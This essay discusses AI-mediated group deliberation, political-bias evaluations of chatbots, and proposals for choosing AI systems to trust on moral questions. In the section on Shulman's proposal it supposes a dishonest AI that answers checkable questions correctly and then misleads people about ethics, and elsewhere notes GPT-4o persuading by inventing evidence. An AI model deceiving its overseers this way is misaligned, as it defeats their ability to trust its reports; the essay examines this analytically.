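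Given the same opinions from the five people, the machine would produce the same statement whether or not 16-year-olds would vote wisely. It tracks truth only as well as the group does, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it can't check facts, so ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), many of the same researchers explain that they deliberately set aside the quality of information in the original design. A vague statement gives people less to reject, and the researchers warn that seeking endorsement from much larger groups might produce short, bland statements.

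Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view, because people may endorse one that fairly describes what they still disagree about. Such a statement is useful, and a negotiator might value it more than a verdict. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a deeper objection from Volpe, who argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. A system designed to produce agreement may therefore conflict with the free exchange of reasons that was supposed to give agreement its value.

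Later experiments have found that the benefits depend on the task and on what researchers measure. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed how to divide real money between charities, and groups that agreed had more influence over the final donations. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because it was already high, but people preferred having one. Many praised the facilitators for including everyone, although the facilitators did not make members' shares of the conversation more equal.

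The facilitators also changed where the money went, which measures of agreement or satisfaction alone would not have shown. Groups with one type of facilitator gave a charity for women 5.5 percentage points less of their budget than groups without a facilitator did. Transcripts suggest that the AI often repeated unusual proposals when summarising the discussion, which made them more prominent.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising opinions from up to 300 people per question and found the summaries tended to under-represent minority views. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), groups that included AI agents could converge strongly, but the wording they converged on was more abstract and less informative.

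The AI can also prepare people for a discussion without proposing an answer. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had people spend seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Their groups then scored modestly higher on an index of discussion quality than groups whose members had watched an unrelated video. If scores follow a bell curve, a random chatbot group would outscore a random video group about 59% of the time. Groups score higher on this index for giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and trying to build consensus. These habits probably help people find mistakes, but a group can practise all of them and still reach the wrong conclusion.

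### Better answers or rightful authority

The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends deliberation by arguing that it tends to produce better answers. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that many people who think differently can solve problems that a few experts who think alike would fail to solve. One of her examples is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a jury begins 11 to 1 in favour of convicting a boy of murder and ends by acquitting him. One juror grew up around knife fights and knows how people hold a switchblade, and another has noticed marks on a witness's nose that show she wears glasses.

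The other jurors can see why these points matter once somebody mentions them, so the film comes close to meeting Laughlin's conditions. Landemore also draws on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals. The theorem assumes that everyone ranks solutions the same way, so when one person finds an improvement, the others can recognise it. People who disagree about inheritance tax may rank the solutions differently. When discussion ends in a vote, Landemore relies partly on the jury theorem, which helps only if voters are right more often than not. She accepts that her argument assumes a standard for good decisions that is independent of the procedure used to reach them.

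In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund asks why people should obey a decision they think is wrong. He compares democracy to a jury trial, where we have reason to respect even a mistaken verdict because of how the court reached it. Fairness alone can't explain this, because a coin toss is fair and no court should convict people that way. Estlund therefore requires a procedure that does better than chance, and people with any reasonable point of view must be able to accept that it does. He rejects rule by experts because knowing the right answer doesn't entitle someone to rule, and reasonable people can dispute who the experts are.

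AI mediation would have to meet the same requirement, and some people are wary of it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany that found participants were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it.

Estlund judges whether democracy does better than chance by looking at disasters that nearly everyone recognises as bad, such as famine, genocide and economic collapse. These disasters give us something like an answer key for part of politics. Amartya Sen observed, for example, that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine. But that record is weak evidence that democracies are also good at weighing the claims of heirs against those of the poor.

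Estlund's defence also concerns whether people have a reason to go along with a decision, while a long reflection would need to reach the right one. A fair procedure can provide that reason, especially when people can reverse the decision at the next election. But if humanity used a fair procedure to decide what to do with the universe and got it wrong, the procedure's authority would not reduce the loss.

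### Groups that move apart and groups that move together

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has collected evidence that discussion often makes like-minded people more extreme. In 2005 he, David Schkade and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people from two cities in Colorado, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. The participants discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups with others from their own city. Afterwards, the liberals were generally more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in their private answers. Views within each group had also become more alike. The discussions in both cities might well have counted as successes by the measure of agreement used for the Habermas Machine.

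Polarisation can happen even when everybody reasons well. Suppose five people in one city start out undecided, and each has heard one argument for a policy that the others haven't. Each argument doubles the odds that the policy is right, so each person is 67% confident. After they share all five arguments, the odds are 32 to 1 and everyone is 97% confident. In another city, five people do the same with five equally strong arguments against the policy, and their confidence in it falls to 3%. If all ten people had shared their arguments, they would have ended at 50%. Both groups became far too confident in their conclusions because each heard only its own members' arguments.

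James Fishkin designed deliberative polls to avoid this problem. Organisers recruit a random sample of the public and send everyone balanced briefing materials. Participants then talk in mixed, moderated groups and question competing experts. Organisers survey them before and after. In Texas in the late 1990s, electricity companies held eight such polls, and the share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. At a 2019 event with more than 500 American voters, Republicans' support for admitting fewer refugees fell from about two thirds to about one third, and Democrats' support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from about 60% to about 20%.

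Participants in these polls usually answer more factual questions correctly afterwards. This is evidence for Landemore's view, because factual questions have an answer key. She can also reply to Sunstein that his groups lacked the diversity her argument depends on. For Estlund, the Colorado groups are a warning that a discussion can be fair to everyone present and still mislead them all.

Neither kind of evidence shows that people's values improved. The Texans may have learned facts about energy that justified paying more, or they may have responded to what the organisers chose to put in the briefing. Fishkin's organisers typically ask people with opposing interests to approve the materials. This guards against an obvious slant but can't reveal an assumption that all of them share. Organisers could also run the poll twice, with briefings written by rival teams. If the two samples moved in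 opposite directions, at least one briefing would have misled people.

### Tests of political even-handedness

AI developers have to decide how a chatbot should answer when someone asks about abortion or immigration. Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political bias in late 2025. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic released its test during a Trump administration campaign against "woke AI".

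Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* describes a test that uses pairs of prompts asking for the same kind of help with opposing positions on 150 topics in American politics. One prompt might ask for an essay in favour of stricter voter identification laws, and the other an essay against them. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges whether one response is better or the two are similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability of at least 50%. The test separately measures how often a model refuses and how much it acknowledges opposing views.

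According to The Decoder, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

To check the grader, Anthropic compared its verdicts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of pairs. Some of this agreement could be due to chance, because most pairs counted as even-handed. Two graders who each gave that verdict at random 90% of the time would agree on 82% of pairs. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

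OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) asks models five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's political language, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering the sides unequally, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The reference answers that OpenAI created to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero.

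These tests catch real faults, such as a model giving one side a long essay and the other a sentence, without anyone having to know which side is right. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic's admission that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". An argument like Estlund's also supports even-handedness. A company whose chatbot talks to millions of people has no special right to settle their political disagreements, even if its opinions are correct.

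But two equally misleading essays could pass Anthropic's main test, because its criteria for requests to argue a position are evidence and persuasiveness. Accuracy is a criterion only for explanations, analysis and advice, and even there the final question is whether the two responses are similarly helpful. OpenAI presents its test as part of a principle called "Seeking the Truth Together", but *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* argues that what the test measures has little to do with seeking truth.

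The problem is worse when one side has the facts wrong. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) treats false balance as a separate form of political bias, in which a fringe view and a consensus view are presented as equally valid. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cites evidence that including a false position can sway an audience even when a fact-check accompanies it.

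The experiments on conspiracy theories show how accuracy and balance can conflict. GPT-4o was about equally persuasive for and against the theories when it was free to invent evidence, but not when the researchers told it to be accurate. A test that rewarded equal persuasiveness would have given a higher score to the version that made things up.

OpenAI partly allows for this. Its grader doesn't penalise factual disagreement with a user as dismissive, and it requires balanced coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Somebody has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. Evidence can settle whether vaccines cause autism, but on moral questions the decision usually follows current opinion. In 1900, a test of this kind would probably have asked for equally good essays for and against letting women vote. Few developers would include that pair today, although no experiment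 has settled the question.

*Polistemics* (2026) tests models on questions about parties in German and Dutch elections, and scores them on impartiality, faithfulness to their sources, and whether their confidence fits the evidence. With good information, the models treated the German parties almost equally. When information was missing or contradictory, their scores differed more between parties, and in one case a model scored 28 points lower on the left-wing party Die Linke than on the others. These gaps came mainly from unfaithful reporting and misplaced confidence, and only slightly from differences in impartiality. Developers can check for such errors against what a party has published, but this won't tell them whether its policies are right.

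## Testing methods of reasoning where answers are known, then applying them to ethics

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed deciding which AI systems to trust on moral questions by how well they answer questions that people can check. Bentham's Bulldog describes the proposal in *Can AI do philosophy?* and calls it arguably the most promising plan for getting good philosophy from AI.

### Shulman's proposal

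Developers would first build several extremely capable AI systems, each with a different "epistemic constitution", a set of general rules for forming beliefs. One system might rely heavily on intuitions and another hardly at all. Some might prefer simple theories even when these fit the data less well. Others might trust judgments about particular cases more than general principles.

The developers would then test every system on questions that have answer keys. The systems could prove theorems, predict the results of new experiments, and forecast events under a proper scoring rule. Finally, people would ask the most accurate systems the moral questions and trust the answers.

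The argument for testing methods of reasoning where answers are known is that bad habits of reasoning tend to cause errors in every subject. A system that ignores evidence against its favourite theory will make mistakes in physics, and probably in ethics too. Moral rhetoric also can't help a system pass the tests, because nobody hears its moral arguments until after the selection. That is an advantage over rewarding models for donations, ratings or philosophers' grades.

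The proposal assumes that the systems honestly report their conclusions. A dishonest system could answer every checkable question correctly and then mislead people about ethics, just as advisers who had been right four times talked people out of a correct answer to the fifth question.

Even honest systems might fail when they apply their methods to ethics. Reasoning well about the physical world may mostly require finding simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may also require starting with the right intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog raises this problem and hopes that the training would improve the systems' intuitions too. For example, people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture it, and a superintelligent system presumably wouldn't. This could matter for the population question, since our reaction to a trillion people may partly reflect our inability to imagine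 that many. But a system that imagined them perfectly would still have to decide how much a barely happy life is worth.

### Eight methods and five survivors

Suppose a developer builds eight systems and tests them on the same 10,000 checkable questions. One gives so much weight to simplicity that it ignores data that don't fit its theories. Another adopts theories so complicated that they fit the old data perfectly but predict new data badly. A third gives vivid examples more weight than statistics. The developer discards these three, and the other five all score 96%.

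The five differ only in how they settle conflicts between moral principles and moral judgments about cases. The developer asks each of them whether a trillion people at level 3 are better than ten billion at level 100. All five find the principles in the three-step proof plausible and the conclusion repugnant. Say that the principles count 8 points in favour of the larger population and the reaction to the case counts 6 points against it. A system that gives cases a weight of *w*, and principles the remaining weight, arrives at a total of

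8(1 − *w*) − 6*w* = 8 − 14*w*

and prefers the larger population if the total is positive.

| Weight on cases (*w*) | Score on checkable questions | Total | Preferred population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | +6.6 | Larger |
| 0.3 | 96% | +3.8 | Larger |
| 0.5 | 96% | +1.0 | Larger |
| 0.7 | 96% | −1.8 | Smaller |
| 0.9 | 96% | −4.6 | Smaller |

The tests removed three bad reasoners but didn't settle the moral question. No number of extra test questions would settle it, because *w* doesn't affect any answer the developer can check. A vote among the remaining systems would favour the larger population by three to two, but only because of which systems the developer happened to build. If the middle system had used a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5, its total would have been −0.4 and the vote would have gone the other way.

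The stakes of disagreements like this could be very high. Total utilitarianism values the larger population at 3 trillion and the smaller at 1 trillion. A critical-level theory that subtracts 5 from each person's wellbeing values them at −2 trillion and +950 billion, so the better world according to one theory could be worse than nothing according to another. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, suggests that the best world according to critical-level theories might achieve only about 1% of the value that total utilitarians think possible.

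The developer could try to break the tie by making each system give intuitions the same weight in every subject. A low weight would probably work best in physics, since many of its best-supported theories are deeply counterintuitive. But physicists can overrule an intuition because experiments contradict it. In ethics, trusting intuitions less would weaken both sides of the argument, because the principles used to overrule our reaction to the trillion people also rest on intuitions, such as the thought that adding happy people while benefiting everyone else can't make things worse.

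Another option is to add moral questions on which nearly everybody agrees, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun. This would catch systems with horrifying views, but all five survivors would probably pass. The answer key would also be made of people's moral opinions, so it would not be independent of those opinions.

### When the survivors agree

Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting the systems where they agree. If systems with very different rules of reasoning reach the same answer, that is some evidence that they are tracking the truth. In the example, all five survivors might reject average utilitarianism. Their answer would then not depend on *w*, so a mistake about *w* could not explain it. People conducting a long reflection would find it useful to know which of their conclusions depend on such choices.

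The systems could still agree because they share some other source of error. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that the philosopher David Freeborn gave various AI models the questions from the 2020 PhilPapers survey. The models often agreed with one another where philosophers disagree, even when their developers market them as ideologically different. For instance, they tended to favour vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat. Freeborn thinks training data and developers' standing instructions may account for the models' positions.

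If developers varied the systems' rules of reasoning but trained them all on much the same text, the systems that survive Shulman's tests might agree because of that shared text. Developers could check this by training some systems on very different text, perhaps leaving out modern moral philosophy altogether. If those systems still agreed with the rest, shared text would be a less likely explanation.

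### A small trial in decision theory

Researchers can use decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, to see how skill on checkable questions relates to opinions on contested ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains the field's best-known puzzle, Newcomb's problem. Box A contains $1,000, and you can take both boxes or only box B. Before you choose, someone who predicts people's choices almost perfectly has put $1 million in B if they expected you to take only B, or left it empty if they expected you to take both.

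Evidential decision theory recommends the choice that would be the best news about what you will get. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, that choice is taking only B, because people who do so can expect $990,000, while people who take both can expect $11,000. Causal decision theory recommends the choice that will cause the best result. That choice is taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the boxes, and taking both always gets you $1,000 more than taking B alone.

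People who disagree about which theory is right can agree about what each theory recommends. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues used this to build a benchmark, DTBench. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, which a second expert checked, and 130 questions about contested attitudes. Random guessing scores 40% on the questions with correct answers. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes one of the attitude questions, about two exact copies of an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

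Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with higher scores on the checkable questions leaned more towards evidential decision theory on the contested ones. Anthropic found the same pattern in its own recent models. When a model used more computing power to answer, both its score and its agreement with evidential decision theory tended to rise.

The hopeful interpretation is that evidential decision theory is closer to the truth and better reasoners are more likely to notice, which is the sort of link Shulman's proposal needs. But the same pattern could appear if the theory were false and models learned the skill and the opinion from the same sources. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an informal comparison in which the leading models all took only box B, suggests that this view may be more common among people who write about decision theory online. A model that had learned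 more from those writers would answer more of the checkable questions correctly and share more of their opinions. Expertise doesn't seem to lead people to the same view, since most decision theory specialists in the 2009 PhilPapers survey favoured taking both boxes.

Training could also change a model's opinions for reasons unrelated to their truth. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, may push models towards causal decision theory. For example, 20 copies of a model might play one another in a game where a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the other player gains 3. Each copy gets 2 points per game if all of them cooperate and nothing if all of them defect. But in a mixed group, defectors average at least 1 point more per game than cooperators. A developer who reinforced above-average scores would therefore teach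 the model to defect, and the model might carry the reasoning behind that choice into its answers about philosophy.

Cooper, the expert who checked the benchmark, points out that some of the attitude questions also measure other things. In one, an AI assistant notices that its user's program will learn to behave more as causal decision theory recommends than as evidential decision theory does, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. "No" counts as the causal answer, but someone who prefers evidential theory might also answer "no" because they think a warning isn't necessary.

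The benchmark is also becoming too easy to distinguish the best reasoners. Cooper and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of the checkable questions right, which leaves only about eight mistakes. Once several models score that highly, their scores, like those of the five survivors, won't help anyone choose between their opinions.

### Graders who train their successors

Bentham's Bulldog also describes an "escalating ladder" that would use human judgment of philosophy mainly at the start. Philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they reason, and developers would adjust the systems to earn better grades. Once a system was somewhat better at philosophy than its human graders, it would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that. The graders would try to ignore whether they agreed with a conclusion, unless it was so wrong that the reasoning must have failed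 somewhere.

This plan works only if good philosophy is easier to recognise than to do. Many people can see that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher, though few of them could match him. The same is often true in mathematics. Experts failed for decades to find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but anyone with some patience can check it.

But we recognise that the counterexample is right by doing the arithmetic. People who admire Parfit usually know his reputation and know that able critics have discussed his arguments for years. Graders would have no such help with a new argument from an AI system. In the counterexample game, even trained people often disagreed about fresh examples, and the worthless critique about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs fooled Claude Opus 4. Newer models' grades are closer to those of human graders, but matching people's grades can't show that a model recognises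 good philosophy better than people do.

Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, discussed the plan with its author on a podcast and doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. They also considered whether people could tell that an AI system was superhuman at philosophy, since it is hard to evaluate work beyond one's own level.

A small chance of failure would compound over many generations. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing on sound standards, the chance that ten in a row do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Developers of chess programs can detect a bad generation because it loses games to the previous one. But philosophical graders with bad standards would approve of successors with the same standards, just as people in Nguyen's runaway echo chambers choose advisers who share their mistakes.

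One safeguard is to train several lines of graders separately and trust the conclusions on which they converge. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the graders might never converge, because the best possible Kantian may be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the best possible utilitarian, but replies that people with enough skill in philosophy may be able to see which moral theories are true, just as people with enough skill in biology can see that evolution is true. But biologists also have fossils and DNA, which anyone who denies evolution has to explain. Moral philosophers rely much more on intuitions, and very skilled philosophers already defend both Kantian and utilitarian theories.

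### Doing philosophy without understanding how it works

We could judge these plans more easily if we knew what makes philosophical reasoning correct. Wei Dai calls the study of this question metaphilosophy and thinks we understand too little of it. *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* describes how Dai's early interest in science led to probability theory, which seemed to give an elegant account of scientific reasoning. A scientist can start by giving every hypothesis a probability, higher for simpler ones, and then revise the probabilities as evidence arrives. We have no similar account of how to choose a value for *w*.

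This makes it hard for Shulman's proposal to meet the standard that Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues set for trusting an uncalibrated instrument. Tests in mathematics and forecasting could show that a system's method works in those fields. But without some metaphilosophy, it is hard to see how anyone could understand the method well enough to expect it to work in ethics too.

Dai has warned for years that AI could be "differentially bad at philosophy", partly because training depends on huge amounts of data or on fast, easily obtained feedback, which philosophy lacks. AI might then speed up science and manipulation much more than it helps people decide what is worth doing. Cooper and colleagues agree that models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify. Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models above most undergraduates in philosophy but below doctoral students, whereas in mathematics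 they have solved problems that professionals had failed to solve for decades.

A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* doubted that metaphilosophy is the right thing to work on. They thought that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and expected to learn more philosophy by building a company. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had ever clarified that way. The commenter also suggested that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, and Dai accepted that this was possible. If so, *w* would have no correct value, and developers who looked for one would in fact be choosing it.

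The essay's best reply to such doubts is that people already seem to know many things that nobody can verify. We know that the universe is billions of years old, although no observation could rule out that it appeared five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories. Evolution selected our ancestors for survival and reproduction rather than philosophical ability, but this produced a general ability to reason that also works on philosophy. Developers will aim for philosophical skill more directly, so Bentham's Bulldog expects them to do at least as well. Developers may not need a theory of philosophy first, just as people spoke grammatically before anyone wrote a grammar.

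Bentham's Bulldog argues that people seem to know things about subjects such as the nature of time, which don't depend on anyone's attitudes. This is a reply to a possible objection that moral knowledge is easy to explain if moral truths depend on what we would value after reflection, because then we are only learning about ourselves.

The reply is convincing about some kinds of philosophical knowledge. One of the essay's examples is that philosophers now know logical positivism is false. In its best-known form, it held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or can be verified by experience. Critics pointed out that this view fails its own test. Shulman's method should favour systems that are good at finding problems like that, since mathematicians need the same skill. It should also favour systems that reject needlessly complicated stories about a five-minute-old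 universe, since scientists reject them too. But the five survivors could all have these skills and still disagree about the trillion people.

Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know the answer to Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about probability. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget any earlier waking. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? Some philosophers say a half, and others, including Bentham's Bulldog, say a third. Bentham's Bulldog invites readers who disagree to substitute another example of philosophical knowledge. They may well have one, but a developer testing an AI system against what philosophers know would first have to decide whose examples to use.
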